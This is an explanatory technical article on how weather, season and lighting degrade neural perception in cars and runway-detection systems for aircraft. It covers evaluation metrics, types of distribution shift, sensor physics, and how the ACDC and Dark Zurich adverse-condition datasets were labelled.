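# How weather, season and light change what learned perception sees in cars and aircraft

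## What learned perception does and why weather matters to it

Learned perception is the use of neural networks to find objects and surfaces in sensor data, usually camera images. Cars with driver assistance or self-driving functions use it to locate other vehicles, people and the edges of the road, and aerospace companies are developing it to find the runway during landing. Engineers train these networks from examples instead of writing rules for what a car looks like. They collect thousands of images, label each one with the right answer, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the network's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The network's abilities therefore depend heavily on its training images, most of which show clear days.

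*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) defines "normal conditions" as daytime and clear weather, with no precipitation and no snow on the ground. Fog, rain, snow, night and glare count as adverse conditions only when they degrade the sensor data or change how the scene looks.

### Boxes and pixels

Most of the research concerns either segmenters, which assign a class to every pixel, or detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them.

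The usual road example of segmentation is Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues introduced it in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). The input is one photograph from a camera behind the windscreen. The output is an image of the same size in which each pixel is labelled with one of 19 classes, such as road, pavement, person, car or sky. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb appears as a person-shaped patch with "road" around its feet. People trace the outlines by hand, which took more than an hour and a half for each of the 5,000 finely labelled images.

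*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system whose first stage is a detector. The detector receives an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from a point between 6 km and 280 m before the runway threshold, the line where the landing surface begins. It outputs a box around the runway, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software crops the image to that box, a second stage locates the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation uses the corners to find the aircraft's position and orientation. If the detector misses the runway, the later stages have no cropped image to process.

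### How the scores work

A predicted box almost never exactly matches the labelled one, so evaluators score how closely the two match using intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

For example, a labelled runway box might be 100 pixels wide and 50 high, with an area of 5,000 square pixels. The detector draws a box of the same size, but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share an area of 80 × 50 = 4,000 and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67.

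Whether an overlap of 0.67 counts as a hit depends on the threshold. The Pascal VOC challenge, an annual competition whose rules became conventions of the field, required an overlap above 0.5, as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues recount in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.7 for runways, because a landing aircraft needs a tighter fit. Under their rule, the box above produces two errors: a false positive, because the box doesn't match a runway, and a false negative, because the real runway is left without a matching box.

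Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a set of images contains 10 cars and the detector draws 8 boxes, 6 of which match different cars, precision is 6/8 = 75% and recall is 6/10 = 60%. Duplicate boxes count as errors, so five boxes on one car make one correct detection and four false ones.

Reporting lower-confidence boxes can raise a detector's recall but lower its precision. Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off. The evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, notes precision and recall at each step down the list, and takes roughly the area under the resulting curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes, and often over overlap thresholds too. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite*, for instance, averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For the same boxes on the same images, one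 of the runway detectors that Bougacha and colleagues trained scores 97% at a threshold of 0.5, 81% at 0.75 and 70% when averaged over thresholds. A score in fog is therefore comparable with a score in sunshine only if both use the same rule.

AP also doesn't measure how a detector performs at the single confidence threshold a running system has to use. Dario and colleagues chose 0.695 for their detector. AP depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence, so if fog halved every score, AP would not change, but the system would output no boxes because every score would be below the threshold.

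For a segmenter, the evaluator applies the same ratio to pixels. For the class "person", that means counting the true positive, false positive and false negative pixels over the whole test set:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The mean over all classes is the mIoU, which runs from 0 to 100%. Its realistic floor is above zero, since Cordts and colleagues scored roughly 10% by ignoring the image and giving each pixel the most common class at that position. Every class has equal weight in the mean, so motorcycles count as much as road. Within a class, objects that cover more pixels count for more, and a car 10 metres ahead covers about a hundred times as many pixels as the same car at 100 metres. A segmenter could therefore miss most of the distant cars in fog and still have a respectable IoU for cars.

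### Distribution shift

These scores apply to a wet November evening only to the extent that the evening resembles the test images. The Cityscapes images resemble it poorly because Cordts and colleagues recorded in spring, summer and autumn and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed specialised techniques and datasets.

Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use a distribution shift. If x is the image and y the correct labels, the training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), and the data in use follow another, q(x, y). Where p and q differ matters a great deal in practice.

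In covariate shift, the inputs change, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the right answer for a given input stays the same, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Similarly, a car at night is still a car, but the image shows two bright lights and a faint outline instead of painted metal. Dario and colleagues classify changing weather and lighting as covariate shift, which is correct for much weather. In these cases the image still contains the answer, so a better model could find it.

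Weather also changes how often things occur; fewer people cycle in snow, for example. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines prior probability shift, or label shift, as a change in how common each class is, q(y) ≠ p(y), while each class looks the same as before, q(x | y) = p(x | y). Such a shift can greatly reduce a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, even if the detector works as well as it did in July. Suppose it finds 90% of cyclists and draws 10 false cyclist boxes per 1,000 images. If those images contain 100 cyclists, it draws 90 correct boxes and 10 false ones, a precision of 90%. If they contain only 10 cyclists, it draws 9 correct boxes and 10 false ones, and precision falls to 47%.

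Dense fog can also remove information from the image, which is a different problem from covariate shift. Covariate shift assumes that the image still determines the answer to the same degree, and in dense fog it does not. A patch of even grey that means "sky" in a summer photograph may, in fog, hide a lorry or an empty road. The pixels can be identical in both cases, so no rule based on those pixels alone can be right in both. A model can guess from context (roads usually continue) or output low confidence. Another sensor or driving closer might help, but more training on the same pixels will not. Sakaridis and colleagues use the term "invalid regions" for such areas, which even a person cannot make out, and both ACDC and the smaller night-time dataset Dark Zurich mark them.

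A real snowy street combines all of this. The road is white, most cyclists are gone, and flakes on the lens hide part of the pavement. Nobody can tell from a drop in mIoU how much of it a better model could recover.

A detector's overall score also depends largely on the mix of conditions in which its test data were recorded. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this kind of change as sub-population shift: the data are a weighted sum of groups, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and only the weights change, to Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). For example, a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians in clear weather and 70% in rain would have a recall of about 94% on a test set with 5% of its pedestrians in rain, but 85% in a city where that share is 40%.

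Sunny images may also be harder for a network than cloudy ones. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on 500 of their images and scored it on different slices of the test set. City size and geography changed the score by less than 1.5 percentage points, but the network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the test set as a whole. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, and checked this using the outside temperature logged by the car. The network scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold days and 0.9 points lower on images from warm days. Training specifically for cold or warm days helped on those days but not on the balanced set. Temperature is a crude stand-in for cloud cover, and this was an early network with very little training data, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current models. But the results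 do show a seasonal effect, even in a dataset with no winter images.

### What sets weather apart from other shifts

Perception can also fail on new kinds of objects, such as a type of vehicle that was in none of the training images. Dario and colleagues call this semantic shift, and nobody can predict the date when it will occur.

Weather, season and light conditions recur. Night falls every day and, in much of the world, snow falls every year, so a developer can plan to record them. These conditions are also predictable to varying degrees. Anyone can calculate the sun's height over a runway years in advance. Rain can be forecast hours or days ahead, though a fog patch on one stretch of motorway is much harder to predict. An operator can take these predictions into account before setting out.

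Weather conditions also vary in intensity. "Rain" covers everything from a few drops to a cloudburst, and a test set labeled "rain" contains only the rain that fell on the recording days. It would be useful to know the intensity at which a detector stops being good enough, but a yes-or-no label for rain does not provide that.

A component that passes its tests in summer will also have to work in winter after it is approved. The UN regulation on automated driving adopted in June 2026 requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, with evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026). Competent drivers can drive in winter, but a road trial covers only the weather that occurs while it runs. A proposed global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), includes monitoring and reporting after deployment, which would detect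 a winter problem during winter, when the vehicles are already on the road.

### The operational design domain

A manufacturer can also exclude winter from a system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Dario and colleagues trace the idea to automotive safety, where it covers things like weather, geography and time of day. The European aviation regulator EASA has since adapted it to individual machine-learning components.

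The runway datasets cover a narrow range of conditions. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the dataset, restricts the main task to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation, with the runway fully in view. A system limited to these conditions would still be useful. Aircraft can already land automatically in bad weather, though this requires costly installations and reduces the number of landings per hour. In good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway, and Ducoffe and colleagues cite findings that most non-commercial aeroplane accidents happen during landing in good weather, often through errors of human perception.

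Bougacha and colleagues kept the restriction because they wanted to compare images from several virtual globes and flight simulators, some of which cannot render night or bad weather. The restriction is therefore not evidence of how a detector would perform in haze.

Stating a domain is also easier than staying inside it. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images from the first LARD dataset and found that only about 64% lay within the stated domain, judged only by the aircraft's position and attitude. They could not check the weather condition because the image records contain no weather data. The problem is harder for a vehicle in traffic, which has to recognise while moving that conditions have left the domain. This is the issue in a US investigation of Tesla.

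Anyone who wants to use learned perception beyond clear daylight needs to know how much accuracy it loses in each condition, on the road and in the air. They also need to know how much of that loss developers can recover by adapting a model to the new condition, and how much developers would miss unless they tested each condition separately.

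## How fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare change the sensor data

A camera pixel measures how much light arrives from one direction, and each adverse condition disturbs that measurement differently. Some effects only change how the scene looks, which a network can learn from examples. Others remove information. In dense fog, for example, the pixel values of two different scenes may differ by less than the random noise, so a network can't reliably tell them apart.

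### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets a few thousandths of a millimetre across, far too small for a camera to see one by one. They scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, which dims the object. They also scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a pale veil over everything. The standard model covers both effects, and Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add artificial fog to Cityscapes images. For each pixel:

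I = J·t + L(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the foggy value, J is the value in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance to the object. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through, and β, in inverse metres, measures how thick the fog is. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%. Solving exp(−βd) = 0.05 gives d ≈ 3/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so β is at least about 0.003 per metre.

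With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 m. Suppose that in clear air a dark car has a pixel value of 40 and the road behind it a value of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255 that is proportional to light. If the fog has a value of 200, the model gives:

| Distance | Contrast left (t) | Car | Road | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | 100% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 25 m | 61% | 103 | 139 | 36 |
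| 50 m | 37% | 141 | 163 | 22 |
| 100 m | 14% | 178 | 186 | 8 |
| 150 m | 5% | 192 | 195 | 3 |
| 200 m | 2% | 197 | 198 | 1 |

The veil adds the same amount to both surfaces, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to t. Faint texture disappears first, then weak edges, and finally the outline of the car. Objects close to the camera hardly change.

Colour fades as well, because fog is nearly grey. Its droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and scatter all colours about equally, whereas air molecules scatter mostly blue. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) estimated the fog's colour in over 2,000 real daytime images from two datasets. In one dataset, the average red, green and blue values were 0.637, 0.637 and 0.638.

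At 50 m, this fog has mostly changed the car's appearance. The difference of 22 levels is easy to measure, and a network trained on such washed-out cars can use it. At 200 m the difference is only one level, less than the noise of an ordinary camera. A lorry would stay detectable somewhat further out than a pedestrian, because a network can pool the faint difference over more pixels, but beyond some distance the image contains only fog, which makes that region invalid.

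The model assumes uniform fog and one value of L for the whole image, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally reasonable only by day. For a scene lit by a lamp, *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) replaces J with I₀/d², where I₀ is the intensity of the source, so objects grow dimmer with distance even without fog. Real fog is also uneven. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues filled an indoor test hall with fog and recorded while visibility rose from about 8 m to 100 m. The readings fluctuated as fog drifted against the cold floor and walls, and they recommend using at least 30 seconds of data for each visibility level.

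The same equation applies to the view from an aircraft, but over longer distances. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) uses it only as the physical motivation for a fog simulator, because the experiment did not separately calibrate the camera's response, the exposure or the brightness of the fog.

### Rain and spray

Raindrops are roughly a thousand times wider than fog droplets, and a camera can pick out some of them individually. Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, showed that each drop acts as a wide-angle lens. It gathers light from almost half of the surroundings, often including bright sky, and bends it towards the camera. So although the drop is transparent, its brightness depends little on what is directly behind it. By their formula, a large drop falls at up to about 9 metres per second, so it moves up to about 9 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure and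 leaves a streak in the image.

Most raindrops leave no streak in a photograph. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more for a stationary camera in rain of 50 mm per hour. The rest blend together and dim the scene as fog does. At that rainfall, the attenuation formula they use gives a coefficient (β) of about 0.0043 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 700 m. By this measure a downpour is only as bad as light fog, so attenuation alone can't explain much of the trouble cameras have in rain.

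Longer exposures make rain fainter, because a streak covers any one pixel for only a small part of the exposure and the background contributes light for the rest. Garg and Nayar, in *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, proposed choosing camera settings to suppress rain. In measurements from Columbia University, rain's visibility fell in inverse proportion to the square root of exposure time between 8 and 125 milliseconds, dropping to about a quarter over that range. Long exposures are of limited use on a moving car, because at 50 km/h it travels 1.7 m in 125 milliseconds and the scene blurs along with the rain. At night, streaks are brightest around headlights and street lights, which illuminate the drops as they pass.

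Water on the glass degrades a camera image more than water in the air. A drop in front of the camera acts like a small fisheye lens and shows the scene upside down (*Raindrop Clarity*, 2024). Because the camera focuses on the distant road, the drop appears as a blurred patch. In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), Jobert, Delubac and colleagues put single drops in front of a camera and found that sharpness fell steeply once the drop was about 2 mm wide.

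Such a patch can hide a distant pedestrian completely, and the drop may stay in place for many frames. Earlier frames, or those taken after the next wiper pass, may show what the drop hides, but only a system that combines images over time can use them. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) also treats software as a partial remedy once water has compromised the sensor, and focuses on hardware that keeps the lens clear.

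Rain also makes the road reflective. Headlights and brake lights appear a second time below the real ones, and the sky's reflection can cover the lane markings. A network can learn that lights appearing below the road surface aren't cars, but strong reflections are worse because they can hide the vehicles themselves. In *SemanticSpray++* (2024), which contains recordings of cars following other vehicles on a wet airstrip, sunlight reflected from the ground overexposes parts of the image and hides the vehicle in front.

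The same recordings show blur from spray, the fine droplets that tyres lift off a wet road. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (Walz, Bijelic and colleagues, 2021) notes that spray needs only a wet road, which by its figures occurs about 100 times a year in North America and Europe, against 12 times for dense fog and 5 for heavy rain. The researchers fitted a car with a pump, a 100-litre tank and nozzles, and had it overtake a test vehicle and cut in front. The spray blocked the test vehicle's camera for up to four seconds, even with the wipers at full speed, though they judged this duration only roughly, by eye. At 80 km/h, the test vehicle's speed in the faster trials, four seconds is about 89 m of driving. That matters because the blockage begins when another car has just moved in close ahead.

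### Snow

Falling snowflakes scatter light in all directions and look white or grey. They are usually larger than raindrops and fall more slowly, so they leave blobs or short streaks in the image. A flake close to the lens can cover a distant car, but the flake moves, and the car is usually visible again in the next frame. Flakes that stick to the lens obstruct the view for longer. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver assistance in simulation, models them as particles that attach, build up and slowly drift across the view.

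Snow on the ground makes the road, the pavement and the verge the same colour and covers the kerb between them. Fresh snow reflects most of the light that falls on it, so a camera with automatic exposure takes in less light, and people and cars come out darker than usual. A network can learn to recognise dark figures on a white street fairly easily. But lane markings under 5 cm of snow don't appear in the image, so the network can only infer their position from things like tyre tracks, poles and parked cars.

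### Night

Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that receives N photons on average has a random error of about √N. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes this error, called photon noise or shot noise, as a limit that even a perfect sensor can't avoid. In bright daylight a pixel might collect 10,000 photons, with an error of 100, or 1%. For large parts of a street at night, *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) gives a figure of a few dozen photons per pixel, given small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure.

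With 36 photons the noise is 6, or 17%. A coat that is 20% darker than the wall behind it sends about 29 photons instead of 36, a difference of 7, which is about the size of the noise. By day the same coat would differ from the wall by 2,000 photons, about twenty times the daytime noise. As in fog, a network can average over many pixels, so a whole person may remain visible when the face and hands do not.

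The electronics add further noise. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, write the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = N² / (N + σ² + D)

where N is the detected signal, σ² is the noise from reading out the pixel and D comes from electrons that heat releases in the sensor. N and D grow with exposure time, but σ² doesn't, so a longer exposure always improves the ratio. Its price is motion blur. Four times the exposure gives four times the photons and, when photon noise dominates, halves the relative error. But a cyclist who crosses the road at 5 metres per second moves 8 cm in 16 milliseconds and 32 cm in 64, which is enough to smear the legs and the wheels into the background. A camera can exchange noise for blur, and at a given light level it can't get rid of both.

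Light at night is also uneven. According to Jobert and colleagues, the headlight light reflected from an object falls with the fourth power of distance, because it spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. A pedestrian twice as far away therefore returns a sixteenth of the light. The pedestrian also covers fewer pixels, so the brightness of each pixel falls only to about a quarter. An unlit pedestrian beyond the reach of the headlights may not appear in the image at all.

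Where there is enough light, darkness mostly changes how things look. Shadows point away from lamps, car bodies lose their colour, and windows that are dark by day look bright. Darkness also changes the colour channels less uniformly than bad weather does. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) compared clear and degraded images and found that the changes in different colour channels had a correlation above 0.8 in fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 at night. A correction that shifts all three colours together would therefore suit fog better than darkness.

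### Glare

A camera pixel can hold only so much charge. Once it is full, or saturated, it records the same maximum value however much more light reaches it. A saturated white patch around a low sun therefore looks the same whether or not it contains a traffic light.

Shortening the exposure prevents saturation, but the sensor then collects too few photons from the dark parts of the scene. Liu and colleagues note that headlamps and street lights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them. A sensor with 12-bit linear output has 4,096 levels, so it cannot record both ends of that range in a single exposure.

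The lens also sends some of the light from a bright source to the wrong part of the image. Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter it into haze and streaks. Light also bounces between the glass surfaces and forms bright discs or arcs. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) counts 45 possible double reflections in a lens with five elements, one for each pair of its ten surfaces. Coatings keep each reflection below 1%, so a double reflection has less than a ten-thousandth of the original light. If a lamp is 100,000 times brighter than the dark street around it, the resulting ghost image could still be up to ten times brighter than the street.

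Veiling glare, the part of this stray light that spreads evenly, acts much like the L(1 − t) term in fog. It adds brightness to every pixel and lowers the contrast. Software can subtract the added brightness but not the photon noise that comes with it. Liu and colleagues took night images of a cyclist in front of headlights at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The cyclist at first became easier to see as exposure increased, but at 40 milliseconds the flare spread over much of the cyclist.

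Some car cameras use split pixels, which combine a large light detector with a small one. Liu and colleagues simulated a sensor whose small detector was 100 times less sensitive than the large one and recorded detail where the large one had saturated. In the combined image, a motorcyclist hidden by flare became more visible, and a deer in the dark part of the scene stayed visible. But high-dynamic-range cameras may not cover the full range of brightness in a scene, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A sensor also can't stop stray light that the lens has spread.

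### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. It supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't hinder it, but in fog that light crosses the fog twice. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, model the returning power as proportional to exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α corresponds to β. With α = 0.02 per metre, 14% of the power survives at 50 m and 2% at 100 m, compared with 37% and 14% for the light that reaches a camera. Lidar therefore loses range quickly in fog, but this doesn't make it worse than a camera, because a lidar needs only a detectable echo and a camera needs contrast across a whole object.

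The droplets also send back echoes. If the echo from nearby fog is stronger than the weakened echo from a car, a sensor that keeps only the strongest return reports a point in mid-air and misses the car. Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson (2025), in *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, found that false points are scattered randomly in rain and snow but form something like a wall close to the sensor in dense fog. They cite an earlier test in which one common lidar detected nothing beyond 25 m when visibility was below 40 m, while rain had much less effect.

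Scattered points are fairly easy to filter out because they have few neighbours. The points in a fog wall have many, and *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) warns that they can therefore pass such a filter. Spray causes similar clutter. Walz and colleagues measured a 22 m long cloud of false points behind a car travelling at 100 km/h. Recording several echoes per pulse helps if the car's echo still arrives after the droplets' echo. If fog has absorbed or scattered nearly all of the car's echo, filtering leaves only an empty space where the car is.

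Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. Car radars at 77 GHz have a wavelength of about 4 mm, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, and particles that much smaller than the wavelength barely disturb the waves. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain affects radar more than fog does. Walz and colleagues saw no effect of spray on their radar, though they only inspected its output and didn't measure the signal loss. Panwar and colleagues left fog out of their simulated radar data because they considered its effect negligible, so their dataset can't be used to test that assumption.

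Radar gives only coarse detail. The radar that Walz and colleagues used separates directions about 1° apart at long range, which is 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m. Their camera resolves 0.02°, or 3.5 cm at the same distance. Radar can thus detect something ahead in fog without showing whether it is a person or a post. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists mud and dirt on the protective surface as a fault that can affect every type of sensor, including radar.

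### Thermal and event cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They can therefore detect a pedestrian without any lamp, and headlight glare doesn't affect them. Fog scatters this radiation less than visible light but absorbs part of it, so in thick winter fog both thermal and visible-light cameras lose contrast. A raindrop is opaque at these wavelengths, so it blocks a little of the radiation instead of bending it. Jobert and colleagues found that a 6 mm drop reduced the signal by about 10% and left the image sharp. Several of them work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors, so independent measurements would be useful. Ordinary glass also blocks thermal infrared, so they had to drill a hole in the windscreen and insert a special window.

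Each pixel in an event camera reports changes in brightness as they happen, with very fine timing, rather than sharing one exposure with the other pixels. An ordinary camera adds up the light from a raindrop and the background during each exposure. *EGVD* (2023) points out that this makes the two hard to separate and that motion between exposures goes unrecorded. Event data supply the missing timing. *Dual-Exposure Imaging with Events* (2026) combines event data with a long exposure, which has little noise but is blurred, and a short one, which is sharp but noisy. An event camera still needs light, and falling rain or snow also triggers events. The camera records almost nothing when neither it nor the scene moves, so it works best alongside an ordinary camera.

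## How adverse-condition datasets are recorded and labelled

Measuring how much accuracy a network loses in fog or at night requires correctly labelled images from those conditions, but fog and darkness also make it harder for annotators to see what they are labelling. An annotator who can't tell whether a black patch in a night image is sky or a building has to guess or leave the patch unlabelled. If the guess is wrong, a network's correct prediction is counted as an error.

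BDD100K, the driving dataset of the Berkeley DeepDrive project, includes 10,000 images with pixel labels. Of these, 345 show night scenes, which annotators labelled in the same way as the daytime ones. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, inspected the night images and found severe labelling errors in about 70% of them. For example, annotators had often labelled dark sky as building.

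### The ACDC protocol

ACDC stands for Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. The correspondences are pairs of images that show the same place in bad and good conditions, so that annotators can look up what the weather hides. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside, and proceeded as follows:

1. The team drives a route in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and drives exactly the same route by day in clear weather. A GoPro camera films both drives at 30 frames per second and logs its GPS position.
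2. Software pairs each adverse frame with a clear frame from the same spot. Simply taking the nearest GPS position can go wrong where a route loops back on itself, so the software matches the two whole sequences of positions at once.
3. The researchers pick the images to label by hand, at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.
4. An annotator labels the adverse image on its own and leaves blank every pixel whose class is open to doubt.
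5. The annotator then consults the clear image and the video around the adverse frame, fills in blanks and corrects mistakes. In one snowy scene, a blank area at the lower right became "road" because the clear image showed road there.
6. Pixels whose label changed between the two passes form the mask of invalid regions. Pixels with the same label in both passes count as valid. Anything still unclear stays blank and counts in neither training nor scoring.

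In ACDC, a pixel counts as "invalid" if a person needed extra evidence to label it correctly. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. All 4,006 adverse images therefore took about 13,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work for one annotator.

The clear image helps most with things that don't move. It shows the road, buildings and sky, but its cars and pedestrians are different because the team recorded it on another drive. For moving objects the annotator depends on the video, in which a grey smudge may turn into a car two seconds later. A pedestrian who is invisible in every frame gets no label, and the annotator might label that spot as pavement because the clear image shows pavement there. The annotators had instructions to be conservative, and both passes went through quality control, but reviewers can't catch this error either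 if the person appears in none of the images. The labels in invalid regions are therefore probably more trustworthy for roads and buildings than for people.

The 4,006 images consist of 1,000 each for fog, rain and snow and 1,006 for night. The team uses 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The test share is unusually large because developers can train on many clear-weather images from other datasets. No location appears in more than one of the three sets, even in different weather, so a network can't score well by memorising streets. The team keeps the test labels secret.

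In 2024 the researchers extended ACDC by having annotators split the pixel labels into individual people and vehicles, which took another 0.6 hours per image. These labels allow ACDC to test detectors as well as segmenters. It can also test instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, and panoptic segmentation, which combines those outlines with a class for every background pixel.

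The second addition was labels for 1,503 of the clear images, which brings the total to 5,509 labelled images. A network trained on Cityscapes may do badly on ACDC's rainy images because of the rain, or because its training included no images from this camera. Its score on clear images from the same camera and roads helps to separate the two causes. The separation isn't perfect, because the team mounted the camera outside the windscreen for clear and night drives but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The drop in score measured in rain therefore includes the effect of the glass and any water on it, though a camera inside a real car also films through wet glass.

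### Dark Zurich

The same group had tried paired images on a smaller scale in Dark Zurich. The researchers drove several laps around Zurich, repeating each one on one day from daylight through twilight into the night. They took one frame per second, which gave 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all unlabelled. Some methods use these images to adapt a network from day to night in steps.

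The researchers kept one lap for testing and had 151 of its night images labelled. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) raised the number of labelled night images to 201 and the size of the whole dataset to 8,779 images. Annotators first marked the parts of a night image that they could identify beyond doubt, then labelled the image while referring to the corresponding daytime image.

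In the first version, 56.7 million of the 272.2 million labelled pixels (21%) were invalid. Most segmentation benchmarks exclude such pixels from the score, so they would have ignored a fifth of the labelled area. Twenty of the images were labelled twice, by different people, who agreed on 93.5% of the class labels and 95% of the invalid mask. The 5% disagreement on the mask is about a quarter of the size of the invalid area, so people evidently differ somewhat on what they can make out in the dark.

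### Uncertainty-aware IoU

Ordinary IoU treats a wrong answer in an invalid region like any other wrong answer, and a network gains nothing by signalling that it can't see. To change this, Sakaridis and colleagues let a segmenter answer "invalid" for any pixel where its confidence is below a threshold. An "invalid" answer on a pixel that the human mask also marks as invalid is a true invalid (TI) and earns as much as the correct class. On a pixel that people could identify, it is a false invalid (FI) and costs as much as a wrong class. Uncertainty-aware IoU is then

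UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, 800 visible and 200 in deep shadow. The segmenter labels 700 of the visible pixels correctly and labels the other 300 as road, including all the shadowed ones. It also labels 100 road pixels as person. If it never labels a pixel "invalid", its score is the ordinary IoU, 700 / (700 + 100 + 300) = 64%.

If the segmenter's confidence is below the threshold on 150 of the shadowed pixels and on 50 of the visible ones it had right, the score becomes (650 + 150) / (650 + 150 + 100 + 150 + 50) = 73%. If it is instead below the threshold on 50 shadowed pixels and 150 correct visible ones, the score drops to (550 + 50) / (550 + 50 + 100 + 250 + 150) = 55%. The score therefore rises when the segmenter has low confidence on the same pixels that people are unsure of, and falls when its low-confidence pixels are random.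 However, in an invalid region, a confident guess that happens to be right gets as much credit as an "invalid" prediction.

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues average the score over thresholds from 0 to 1. They tested DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, with three sources of confidence. The first was a constant 100%, which reduces the score to ordinary IoU. The second was the network's softmax output. Softmax turns the network's 19 class scores for each pixel into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence. The third was the human mask, which no real system would have but which gives an upper bound.

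| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Human mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

(The columns for single conditions come from networks trained on that condition alone.)

Using the network's own confidence lowered its overall score from 70.0 to 67.8, whereas perfect knowledge of the invalid regions would have raised it to 73.3. The possible gain is largest at night, at almost 8 points, and is only 1.5 points in rain and snow.

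These figures average over all thresholds, including very strict ones at which a network discards many pixels it had right. That is why they seem to conflict with the earlier result on Dark Zurich, where three segmenters each gained about 3 points by using softmax confidence at the single best threshold. So softmax confidence carries some information about what is invisible, provided that someone picks a good threshold. The 3-point gain is probably optimistic, because the best threshold was found on the test images themselves, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand. Training a network on the human masks didn't solve the problem either. One such method scored 52.0% on ACDC, against 53.0% with constant confidence.

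### The weather that ACDC leaves out

The ACDC team kept only those parts of the recordings in which the fog, rain, snow or darkness was intense. It also allowed only one kind of adversity per drive, so the foggy images show daytime scenes without rain or snow. These choices make differences between methods easy to see, but ACDC can't be used to find the intensity at which a network begins to fail, and its score for rain probably overstates how much performance drops in an average shower.

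Rain at night is missing altogether. A wet road in the dark combines weak light with headlamp reflections, so nobody can work out a network's accuracy there from its separate scores for rain and night.

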